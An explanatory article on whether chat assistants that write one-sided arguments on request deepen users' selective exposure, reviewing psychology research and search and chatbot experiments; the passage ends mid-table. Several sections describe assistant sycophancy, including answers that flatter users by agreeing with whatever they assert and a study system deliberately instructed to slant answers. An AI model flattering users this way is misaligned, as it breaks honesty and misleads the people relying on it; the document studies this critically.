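# Do assistants that argue any side on request deepen users' selective exposure?

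## What are selective exposure and arguing a side on request?

Selective exposure is choosing information that agrees with one's views over information that disagrees with them. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, usually by letting people pick from existing articles or speeches. A chat assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text in response to typed questions, will usually write a new article supporting the user's view if asked. It is hard to tell whether this deepens selective exposure and hardens the beliefs behind it, partly because the complaint that chatbots tell people what they want to hear covers several different things.

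Suppose a resident opposes a plan to build flats on the car park at the end of her street. She asks an assistant to "write the case against it". Later she types "what are the harms of it?", and later still "I think it's a terrible idea, am I right?" All three prompts may produce much the same paragraphs about traffic and shade. But the answers are one-sided for different reasons, and a fix for one may not fix the others.

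### Four ways an answer can tilt

When the resident asks an assistant to "write the case against it", she names a side and knows she will get only that side. The text she gets is an argument on request. It should be one-sided, much as a speechwriter's speech should be, and it need not contain anything false.

"What are the harms of it?" is a directional question because its wording leans towards one answer, whether or not the user means it to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) call such queries "directionally narrow". They asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, and then to write a search term for looking it up. The terms leaned towards what people already believed, yet only 8% said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

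So people can ask a tilted question without a motive for tilting it. They tend to check an idea by looking for cases where it would hold, a habit psychologists call the "positive test strategy". Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, illustrate it with a 1960 puzzle in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and feel confirmed, although the rule was only "increasing numbers". The resident who asks about harms may be doing the same thing in good faith.

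Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. A question like "I think it's a terrible idea, am I right?" invites it. A "yes" is not necessarily sycophantic, since the idea may really be terrible, but an answer that changes with the asker is a sign of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes either way.

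Finally, training may give the model a slant, so that even "what should I know about the plan?" gets a slanted answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, lists embedded political bias separately from sycophancy as a way chatbots can shift opinion. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports on a study in which chatbots' history summaries shifted readers' opinions even though the questions were neutral and the facts accurate.

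These are easier to tell apart with a second neighbour, who supports the flats. If he writes "I think it's a great idea, am I right?" and also gets a yes, that is sycophancy. If both neighbours ask the neutral question and both get an answer that favours building, that is slant, which is congenial (agreeing with the reader's view) for him and uncongenial for her. If he asks for the case in favour and gets as good a brief as she got against, the assistant is even-handed. Even-handedness describes how the assistant handles the two requests together, but each neighbour has still read only one side. If he instead asks for the case *against*, to prepare a rebuttal, he gets the same text as she did, but for him reading it is the opposite of selective exposure.

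This test is a little less clear when assistants store details about their users, because tailoring an answer to the user's politics looks exactly like slant within a single conversation. Columbia Journalism Review describes research with 38 people in which some of these assistants fitted a news update to the user's own politics. The researchers called this "perspective sycophancy".

Models respond more to a request for one side of an issue than to a user's stated belief. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a stated belief on each of ten topics, for example that abortion is totally justified. Some prompts then told the model to focus on reasons supporting or challenging that view before asking for a yes or no. Others only stated the belief and asked the question. Every prompt had a mirror-image version, so a model that ignored the user would score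 0.5. With an explicit instruction, answers went the requested way at rates of about 0.63 to 0.84, depending on the topic. With the belief alone, they matched it at rates of about 0.43 to 0.57, close to no effect.

The forced yes or no makes these rates hard to interpret as a measure of arguing a side on request. A model can write the resident an excellent brief but decline to endorse it when pressed, and the scoring would count that as disobedience. Models are probably more willing to write the brief than these rates indicate.

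### Where selective exposure comes from

The classic explanation is the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Two things a person believes are dissonant if, taken by themselves, one implies the opposite of the other. The resident has spent three months campaigning against the flats. If she learns that they would bring down local rents, which she also cares about, that knowledge is dissonant with her knowledge that she has campaigned against them. Festinger held that dissonance is uncomfortable and that people act to relieve it. She could change her mind, or she could look for more reasons to oppose the flats and avoid anything else in their favour. The second response is selective exposure.

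In Festinger's theory, selective exposure follows commitment. He expected people to search fairly impartially until they had made up their minds, so a newcomer to the street who has not yet taken a side should not behave like the campaigner.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled decades of experiments on selective exposure and found a moderate average preference for information that supports people's existing views or decisions. In the standard experiment, people first report an attitude or make a decision. The researcher then offers them a list of article titles or abstracts, half on their side and half against it, and counts how many they pick from each side. An early study used speeches instead, and mothers who thought child development was mostly genetic, or mostly environmental, overwhelmingly chose to hear the speaker who agreed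 with them.

People sometimes choose one-sided material because it is useful rather than comforting. Hart and colleagues describe experiments in which people who expected to write an essay defending their view picked more material that supported it, because it would help with the task. People who expected a debate picked more from the other side. Requests for one-sided arguments can have the same practical motive. If the resident has three minutes to speak at a planning meeting, it is sensible for her to type "write the case against it", and her chat log would look identical to that of someone avoiding bad news.

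The literature also describes de facto selective exposure, in which people encounter mostly congenial information because of where they live or whom they know, even if they have no preference for it. The resident may read only objections because everyone on her street objects.

### Choosing, interpreting, believing

Selective exposure in the strict sense concerns what a person chooses to read, not what they do with the text afterwards, but the term is sometimes used more loosely. *Exploring Selective Exposure and Confirmation Bias as Processes Underlying Employee Work Happiness*, for instance, uses it both for avoiding opposing messages and for a whole process that starts with avoiding them and also includes misreading and forgetting them. Confirmation bias is the broader term for the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. Motivated reasoning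 is narrower in that it is steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. The 2-4-6 puzzle shows that people can search in a biased way without such a motive.

These distinctions matter because a single experiment can give different answers for each. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a contested policy, such as forgiving student debt, using either a web search tool or one of two versions of a chat system built on GPT-4. All drew on the same balanced set of documents. The researchers measured one-sided asking as the share of a person's queries that agreed with their view minus the share that disagreed, so three agreeing queries and two disagreeing ones give 20%. Web searchers averaged 1.5%, while users of the two chat versions averaged 15% and 16%.

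Afterwards everyone read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, the gap between people's agreement with the two articles was 0.80 for web searchers and 1.79 and 1.89 for chat users. Their stated attitudes on the policy barely changed in any group, and their essays were about equally one-sided. Whether the results suggest an echo chamber therefore depends on whether one looks at the queries or the attitudes. With at most 40 people in each group and three or four queries per person, the study could easily have missed a small change in attitude.

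### The steps that must all hold

*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?*, a project on political conversations with ChatGPT, describes the worry that a model's biases combine with a user's selective exposure, so that the conversation reinforces what was already there. This worry applies to arguing a side on request only if four things are true.

1. Users ask for their own side more than for the other.
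2. The assistant complies and writes a one-sided text.
3. The text makes the user's view more extreme, or makes the user surer of it.
4. The user's next request is more one-sided than the last.

Arguing any side on request deepens selective exposure only if users mostly ask for their own side, rather than the opposing case or both, the text strengthens their view, and their next request is more one-sided as a result. If the text strengthens their view but the next request is no more one-sided than before, the assistant has done some harm once without deepening selective exposure.

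Extremity and certainty can change separately. Suppose the resident rates the plan 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7. Her attitude becomes more extreme if she moves to 1. If she stays at 2 but goes from fairly sure to completely sure, her attitude is no more extreme, but she may be just as hard to talk to. Batista and Griffiths argue that certainty can grow even in a perfectly rational reader with no wish to be right. If a chatbot picks examples to fit her hypothesis and she takes them for a fair sample of the world, each one raises her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth. Their argument depends on her not knowing how the chatbot picked the examples. A person who typed "write the case against it" knows, or at least could tell from her own request, that the examples were picked to support one side.

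The last step gets the least attention, but Sharma and colleagues have some evidence on it. In a second experiment, they biased the chat system towards or against the user's view. One-sided asking was 42.9% with the agreeing system, 15.6% with a neutral system and 12.3% with the disagreeing one. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the comparison between the agreeing and disagreeing systems is cleaner. Nobody had seen an answer before typing the first query, so a gap this large very likely arose in later queries.

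That looks like the start of a feedback loop. But the system in that experiment sided with users whatever they asked, whereas an assistant arguing on request takes a side because the user asked it to. Users also did not clearly notice the flattery, since they rated the agreeing system as hardly more biased towards them than the neutral one. People who ask for a one-sided argument can see that it is one-sided, and they might react differently.

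### Compared with what?

"Deepen" is a comparison, and the answer depends on what the resident would have done otherwise.

A search engine is the usual choice, but it is hardly neutral, because a search for "harms of building flats" also brings back harms. Batista and Griffiths point out that a search engine filters existing text, whereas a language model generates text on demand. This difference may matter little for a famous controversy, since somebody has already written every argument. But for a question about a single local car park, a search might find two items in the local paper, while an assistant can produce a full brief in seconds.

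The evidence comparing chat with search is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found more one-sided asking with chat than with search. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and two colleagues assigned 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how many new arguments people could list afterwards or in how well they reasoned about their position. These results can both be right because the experiments measured different things. Participants in the second experiment were also told to inform themselves, which is different from asking a chatbot to argue one side.

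Partisan media are a much lower baseline. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Should AI Disagree with You?*, Urminsky distinguishes filter bubbles, where a platform picks what people see, from echo chambers, where people pick whom to listen to, and both from the narrowing caused by how people word their own questions. If the resident would otherwise read the protest group's page, she is already in an echo chamber. An assistant that writes her the case against the flats adds little to that, and it would write the case for them just as readily if she asked.

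The same brief looks worse when compared with a balanced assistant's answer. This comparison matters most to people who design assistants, because they can choose which kind to build. But an assistant that is balanced by default, presenting the main views on a disputed question, would still write the resident's brief when she explicitly asked for it. Balance by default would change the answer to "what are the harms of it?" much more than the answer to "write the case against it".

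The remaining baseline is no information at all, which is the easiest to run in an experiment. A persuasive text will often change people's views more than no text, which shows that it can persuade them. This result shows that requesting an argument is worse than finding one only if the resident would otherwise have read nothing, which is quite possible for a plan this small.

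## How strongly did people favour agreeable information before chatbots?

When the psychologists Freedman and Sears reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1965, they found that people who could choose freely contradicted Festinger's prediction about as often as they confirmed it. Two reviews in the mid-1980s were more favourable. Hart and colleagues were the first to estimate the size of the effect, by pooling 91 studies from 67 reports with just under 8,000 participants.

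In most of these studies, people chose from a list of titles, typically two that agreed with them and two that disagreed. In a minority, people rated or ranked the items instead, or researchers timed how long they spent on each. The items could support or challenge an opinion, a decision or a habit such as smoking.

On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views over information that disagreed by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). In terms of odds, they were almost twice as likely to choose the agreeing item as the disagreeing one. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, took a fairly optimistic view of this in an interview with the University of Illinois News Bureau, saying that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

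University students made up 84% of the groups behind the average of 0.36, and the median study dates from 1981. The few samples that included other adults showed a stronger preference, 0.66, so the average may understate the preference of a middle-aged resident opposing a block of flats.

### Defending a view and getting it right

The preference also varied a lot around the average, which Hart and colleagues explain with two motives. Defence motivation is the wish to protect an existing view, and should push people towards their own side. Accuracy motivation is the wish to reach the right answer, and should push people towards the most informative material, welcome or not. The researchers could not observe motives directly, so they compared conditions that should strengthen one or the other.

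| Condition | Preference for own side (d) | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to lasting values, such as abortion | 0.51 | 120 |
| Issue not tied to lasting values | 0.24 | 180 |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 6 |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 6 |
| Articles from experts | 0.41 | 173 |
| Articles from novices or peers | 0.00 | 23 |
| Own side more useful for the task | 0.54 | 17 |
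| Other side more useful for the task | −0.39 | 11 |

Most of these figures fit the defence motive. People favour their own side more strongly when the issue matters to them, and they seem to avoid the other side mainly when it might have a good argument. One experiment presented its low-quality source as a 15-year-old, whose opinion on a financial decision would pose little threat to anyone's own view.

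The evidence for the accuracy motive is weaker than the reversal to −0.39 suggests. Most of those 11 groups were preparing for a debate or dealing with an essay against their own view, and a debater reads the opposing case to beat it. If people wanted accuracy, raising the personal stakes should have weakened their preference for agreeable information, but it did not (0.39 with high stakes, 0.35 with low). They should also have been drawn to opposing articles written by experts, but they did not choose these in large numbers. The data are fairly good evidence that people will read the other side when they have a use for it, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they want to be right.

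The conditions linked to defence accounted for 13% of the variation between groups, and those linked to accuracy added another 7%, so the two motives leave most of the variation unexplained.

Part of Hart and colleagues' analysis bears on whether reading an agreeable text makes the next choice more one-sided. In a 1981 experiment, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, then read something that supported their decision, something that challenged it, both or neither. When they could then choose as much further reading as they liked, those who had read nothing favoured their own side (0.40), while those who had just read supporting material slightly favoured the other side (−0.23), perhaps because reassurance had reduced their desire for more. This is the opposite of the feedback loop that Sharma and colleagues' agreeing chat system seemed to start. Across all the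 studies, people who had just received support also showed a weaker preference for their own side than people who had received neither support nor challenge (0.16 against 0.38). But this difference disappeared when Hart and colleagues looked only at studies that varied support and challenge within the same experiment, so it is weak evidence against a loop.

### Seeking agreement and avoiding challenge

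A score like d is the difference between two preferences, so it cannot show whether people are drawn to their own side or put off by the other. When people can choose only one of two articles, both motives lead to the same choice. *Echo chambers online* (Garrett, 2009) separated the two motives by letting people choose as many articles as they wanted.

Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. Each reader picked an issue, such as gay marriage, and saw the headline, source and a two-line excerpt for each of five current news stories. Readers ticked the stories that interested them, then rated how much they expected each story to support and to challenge their views, on scales from 2 to 10. Garrett's estimates imply that each extra point of expected support raised the odds of ticking a story by about 28%, while each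 extra point of expected challenge lowered them by about 6%. The effect of expected challenge was only marginally statistically significant.

Readers spent longer on stories they had opened if these contained more that they disagreed with. They may have been open-minded, but people also read slowly when they look for flaws. The ratings may also be biased, because readers gave them after choosing the stories and may have persuaded themselves that their choices supported their views. Still, three-fifths of these readers called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share. If they barely avoided opposing views, most people probably avoid them even less.

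This is reassuring for news. A newspaper story about the flats will usually quote a developer as well as a protester, so a reader looking for agreement also meets some disagreement and, on Garrett's evidence, does not much mind. An argument written on request gives only the side requested. The resident may never read the case for the flats, even if she has no aversion to it, because she would have to ask for it separately. Garrett expected trouble if sources became more one-sided. He thought people would probably choose a source that almost always agreed with them over one that almost always disagreed.

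His distinction also explains much of the dispute over how common echo chambers are. An analysis of survey data on the London School of Economics blog site (LSE, 2013) concluded that "echo chamber" was the wrong metaphor for how Americans get their news. It found that they preferred information that affirmed their views but remained willing to look at the other side's. The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they read online, and they may exaggerate how broad-minded they are.

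In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used Facebook's own records to examine what American adults saw on the platform in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of the content in their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so a fifth of them is more than 45 million people. Whether these figures show that echo chambers were common depends on whether the term means a strong lean towards like-minded sources or hearing almost nothing else. By the stricter definition, most users were not in one.

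### Looking for enough reasons

The psychologist Ziva Kunda's view that people need reasons for what they want to believe may explain why agreement attracts them even if disagreement does not put them off much. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and rules, and combine these into new beliefs if necessary. They don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. This leaves them with an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from two other psychologists.

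In one experiment Kunda describes, researchers led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked about their own past behaviour, the first group recalled more introverted memories and did so sooner. But in every condition, students who had been extraverts at the start still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

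The idea that people stop searching once they have enough belongs more to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski than to Kunda, who discusses his model. In his account, people go through much the same sequence of reasoning whatever they want to believe, but the sequence "freezes" at different points depending on their goal. Kunda agreed that a wish might shorten or lengthen the search, but thought it could also change which beliefs a person consulted.

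It is surprisingly hard to show that people stop looking for evidence once they find the answer they want. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019) gives the example of patients, who are less likely to seek a second opinion after good news than after bad. This could be because they wanted good news, or because dire diagnoses are often rare and it is sensible to double-check an unlikely claim, whether or not it is welcome.

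Kunda was writing about searches through memory, which can turn up unwanted arguments. The resident might think of three objections to the flats and then remember the argument about rents, which favours them. If she asks a chatbot for the case against the flats, she gets eight objections and nothing about rents. In Kunda's account, the difficulty of building a respectable case restrains motivated reasoning, and an assistant that argues any side on request removes most of that difficulty. However, it is harder to keep up an illusion of objectivity about a search when the request for one side is still on the screen.

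### Does agreeable information harden belief?

A preference for agreeable information matters little unless the information changes people. People usually cite an experiment on capital punishment to show that it does, though oddly that experiment gave every participant both sides.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people accept confirming evidence at face value but scrutinise evidence against their views. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. For each study, students first saw a card with the result, then a longer description with criticisms of the method. They rated how far their views had moved on a scale from −8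 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) give the full procedure and results in an appendix.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study, while opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points better. After seeing the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become more opposed, by 1.7.

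In ratings from the middle of the experiment, which are less often quoted, both camps said they had moved towards whichever result they had just read. At that point they had seen only the result cards. Supporters moved 0.7 points against the death penalty when they read that it did not deter. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported a 0.7-point shift in favour from the same study, apparently because the extra material gave them points to dispute.

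Critics object that the experiment measured change by asking students how much their views had shifted, a question people may answer by restating which side they are on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to see how general the effect was, and found polarization in reported change on capital punishment, generally stronger among people with extreme attitudes. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found polarization by comparing attitudes measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes, but not often, move from a moderate to an extreme position after reading mixed evidence. They suggested that more of the apparent polarization may come from neutral people working out a position for the first time.

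Guess and Coppock object that the experiment had no control group. Everyone read the same mixed evidence, so the design could not show what effect the evidence had. They repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern, with larger self-reported shifts (2.58 points among supporters and −3.06 among opponents). They then compared people randomly assigned to different amounts of evidence for or against. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

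This is usually taken as good news, because it means that people respond to facts they dislike. But if people move towards whatever evidence they get, a supporter who requests and gets only supporting evidence should become more supportive. The resident could be very open to persuasion and still end up more opposed to the flats because of what she asked to read.

### Changing what people see for weeks

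These were brief encounters with material that the researchers had written. Two field experiments in 2020 changed what people saw in ordinary life.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its more liberal rival CNN for a month, and published the results as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). The viewers earned $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week and took paid news quizzes that checked whether they were watching, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). Wonkette's *New Study* counts 763 participants, of whom 304 switched to CNN and the rest served as a control group.

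The switchers' beliefs about current events changed a good deal. *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that they also became more negative about Donald Trump and other Republican politicians and more favourable to voting by post, but did not change their party or their attitudes to race, climate change or policing. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the effect to "partisan coverage filtering". Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* explains this as networks choosing which information to report according to whether it helps their side. Fox viewers had been missing some stories and hearing slanted versions of others. A brief against the flats likewise leaves out information that doesn't help its side.

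For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the Facebook feeds of a randomly chosen half of their volunteers. Among the 23,377 people analysed, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. In a typical day, the treated group saw 92 like-minded posts, compared with 143 for the control group.

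Showing people fewer like-minded posts made no measurable difference to eight measures of political attitude, including how extreme their views were and how much they disliked the other party. The experiment was big enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. However, people were more likely than the control group to comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

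We probably shouldn't conclude that agreeable information is harmless, for two reasons. First, only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw was explicitly political, so the 51 missing posts a day may have included just a handful about politics. Second, content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, a smaller increase than for content from sources with no clear lean. The Fox viewers, by contrast, got up to seven hours a week of news from the other side.

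For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction moderates them. An assistant that writes arguments on request increases such content, which neither field experiment tested. The closest thing to a test is still Guess and Coppock's experiment, which gave people randomly assigned amounts of evidence about the death penalty.

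### What carries over to a chatbot

The figure of 0.36 does not carry over to chatbots, because it describes how people choose when they are shown both sides. Hart and colleagues excluded studies that offered only one side, since choosing that side means little when there is nothing else to pick. A chatbot's user starts with an empty text box instead of a list of options. In the laboratory, the resident would at least have read the title "New flats would bring down local rents" before passing over the article, but with a chatbot she might never learn that the argument exists. The same strength of preference could therefore leave her knowing less about the other side.

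People favoured their own side more when they chose from longer lists. In one of the pooled experiments, from 2008, people choosing from two items leaned towards opposing information (−0.39), and people choosing from ten leaned towards agreeing information (0.46). An assistant is hard to place on this scale because it can produce any number of items but shows none until asked. Lists also showed who had written each article, and the preference disappeared when the writers were novices. An assistant writes both cases in the same competent voice, so it is probably closer to an expert than to a novice.

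Typing a question is more like the positive test strategy, in which people trying to find out whether a stranger is an extravert, for example, tend to choose questions like "Do you enjoy parties?" Hart and colleagues excluded experiments on this strategy because a leading question can get an unwelcome answer, as the stranger may hate parties. A directional question to a chatbot can also get one, and the resident who types "what are the harms of it?" could hear that there are few. But when someone asks a chatbot to argue for one side, the request settles which side the answer will take. Later experiments with search engines and chatbots look at how people word their own questions, which studies that gave people a menu could not do.

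The findings about people's motives are more likely to hold for assistants. People should still favour their own side more on issues that touch their values, and still want the other side's case before a debate. Garrett's finding that people only weakly avoid opposing views probably holds too, which suggests that most users would read an opposing case if it appeared beside their own. On a news page somebody else puts that case there, but with an assistant the user has to ask for it or the designer has to decide to include it.

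There is some reason to think that people favour their existing beliefs more when they choose what information they see. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022) describes a simple perceptual task in which people made a choice, then gathered more information before deciding whether to change it. They gathered more about the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, and tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. A perceptual judgement is very different from an opinion about housing. But someone else chose what Lord and colleagues' students, the Fox viewers and the Facebook users saw, and if the result extends to political arguments, such experiments will underestimate the bias that arises when people request their own information.

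## Do users' own questions tilt what they get from an assistant?

When the resident asks a chatbot "what are the harms of it?", she has already left out the benefits. Leung and Urminsky ran a long series of experiments on how often people word their searches this way and how this affects their beliefs. Most of the experiments used Google, and a few used a chatbot.

### How much belief gets into the wording

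In one study, Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people to rate their beliefs on assigned topics, such as the health effects of caffeine, future crime rates and the impact of nuclear energy, and to write search terms for learning more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis scored how far each term leaned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most terms scored 4, the exact midpoint. The share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of the coronavirus.

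The search terms leaned slightly towards what people already believed. The correlation between belief and wording was between 0.13 and 0.24 on the set topics, and 0.34 when people chose their own food or drink. Belief therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in wording at the lowest correlation and about 12% at the highest. Someone who saw only the resident's search term could not guess her opinion of the flats with much confidence.

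Searches outside the laboratory look similar. Of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26% leaned one way, compared with 25% of the caffeine terms that participants wrote. Leung and Urminsky also found that, between the 2020 American presidential election and the inauguration, people in states that voted more Republican searched more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to the same phrases about Biden, with a correlation of 0.53. That is much higher than the correlations among individuals, but state averages usually correlate more strongly because individual differences cancel out.

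In a follow-up to the food and drink experiment, 11% of people said they were looking for confirmation, close to the 8% in the original. Excluding these people hardly changed the results of either experiment. But people were reporting their own motives, and Kunda argued that people don't notice when a wish has influenced their search. It is probably safer to conclude that people rarely set out to confirm a belief than that the belief had no influence on what they wanted to find.

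### What the wording does to beliefs

To test whether the wording of a search matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly gave each participant one of two opposite terms to type into Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Participants then rated their own views. Because the terms were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with similar beliefs, so any gap between them came from the search.

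In a later experiment, 774 people read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of the same terms instead of a page of Google results. The table gives the gap between the two groups' beliefs in standard deviations.

| Topic | Google (d) | ChatGPT 3.5 (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
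| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.50 | not tested |
| Impact of bitcoin on society | 0.69 | not tested |

The printed caffeine effect for ChatGPT, 0.1, cannot be right. Leung and Urminsky report that all four ChatGPT effects were significant at p < 0.001. With about 97 people in each group, an effect of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.5, and the effect would have to be nearly 0.5 to give a p-value of 0.001. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 1.0 is close to the Google result, but this is a guess.

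ChatGPT's replies moved people even though they mentioned the other side. The reply about the benefits of caffeine, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The caveats may have weakened the effect on nuclear energy, where the gap was much smaller than with Google, but there is no sign that they did so on gas prices or crime. Different people took part in the two experiments, so these comparisons are rough. Still, a sentence of caution in an otherwise one-sided reply does not seem to cancel the tilt.

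One objection is that people told to search for "Nuclear energy is good" might guess what the experimenter wanted to hear. Leung and Urminsky tested this for caffeine by showing 251 people the same balanced results under three search terms. The search term made no detectable difference to people's beliefs, so the content of the results was probably what mattered.

A more serious problem is that the search terms were much more one-sided than what people usually type. Only 17% of the terms that people wrote about nuclear energy leaned either way, and probably few of those leaned as strongly as "Nuclear energy is good". The gap of 1.39 therefore shows the effect that a strongly worded search can have, and the average search will have a much smaller one.

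In another experiment, which came closer to ordinary use, people named a food or drink they were unsure about and typed their own search. The researchers secretly replaced the results with those for its "health benefits" or its "health risks". Those who saw benefits rated the item 4.30 for healthiness on a seven-point scale, and those who saw risks rated it 3.62. The printed effect size is d = 1.97, which would be very large, but the test statistic (t = 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom) implies about 0.35. The 1.97 is probably the standard deviation of the ratings, because dividing the difference of 0.68 by 1.97 also gives 0.35.

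The effects can also influence people's behavior. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who read about risks.

### When people choose their own words

Those experiments show that tilted questions can change beliefs, and the surveys of search terms show that people's questions tilt slightly towards what they believe. Leung and Urminsky studied both effects in one experiment with 751 people. Everyone rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched Google with their own term, while the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks".

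People who used their own search terms held on to their earlier beliefs more than people who used the broad one. Each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 points more belief afterwards for people who used their own term, and 0.55 for those who used the broad one, a statistically significant but modest difference (p = 0.029). The direction of people's own wording accounted for only 0.045 of the link between earlier and later beliefs, so most of the link had nothing to do with wording. People who liked caffeine before the search mostly still liked it afterwards, whatever they had typed, presumably because one page of results rarely overturns an opinion.

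In this experiment, tilted wording kept people closer to their starting views than a broad search would have, which is different from making them more extreme. Suppose the resident rates the flats 2 out of 7 and a broad search would have moved her to 3. A narrow search that leaves her at 2 has prevented that shift without making her view more extreme. In a small follow-up, a second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs.

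Leung and Urminsky warn that their results may not extend to people with strong views that they resist changing. Caffeine and gas prices, which they studied, are mild subjects. The resident has campaigned against the flats for three months, so she might word her questions more one-sidedly than their participants did, and the answers might be less likely to change her mind than theirs.

### Chat compared with search

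Sharma and colleagues chose more contentious topics: universal health care, student debt, and federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay. The surplus of queries that agreed with participants' views over queries that disagreed was 15 to 16% with chat and about 1.5% with web search.

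Chat users typed three or four queries each, so their surplus comes to roughly half a query per person. Most queries took no side. In the group that used chat without source links, about 20% of queries seem to have favoured the user's view and 5% the opposite view, leaving three-quarters that did neither. (Sharma and colleagues give these two figures for participants in general, but they differ by exactly the 15.00% reported for this one group.)

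The web searchers favored their own side more in the results they opened than in their queries. On average they clicked on 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed. The gap is about 15% of the clicked articles that took a side, which is close to the chat users' surplus in queries. Chat users have no list of results to choose from, so any preference has to show in their questions. Part of the difference between chat and search may therefore be where people make their selection.

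Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation encourages people to voice opinions. Their chat users wrote longer and more expressive queries than the web searchers, and one complained about overpriced colleges while asking about debt forgiveness. Another typed "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities", which is close to asking the assistant to argue one side. The researchers counted such requests together with directional questions like "What are the benefits of giving federal funding to sanctuary cities?", so their figures don't measure how many people deliberately asked for one side.

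Even people who asked for one side probably got a fairly balanced answer, because the chat system drew on balanced documents and kept a neutral tone. This may be why attitudes barely moved and why people in all three groups favoured their own side in their essays by the same margin, about 35% of sentences. A stronger test would have used an assistant that simply wrote the case for sanctuary cities.

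The clearest sign of polarization in the experiment was that chat users favoured a new article that agreed with them over one that disagreed by a wider margin than web searchers did. But people rated these articles only after the session, so the result could mean either that chatting made people more partisan or that reading whole articles from a search engine made them less so. The groups were also small enough that they could have differed by chance from the start.

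### When the system takes a side

For their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people and gave them a chat system biased either towards or against their view. The system drew only on neutral documents and those from the favoured side, and the researchers instructed it to slant its answers. They compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chat systems in the first experiment. That makes 223 people, although the paper's introduction gives 213, probably by mistake.

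| After using a system that was | Agreeing | Neutral | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of agreeing queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Surplus of agreeing sentences in the essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

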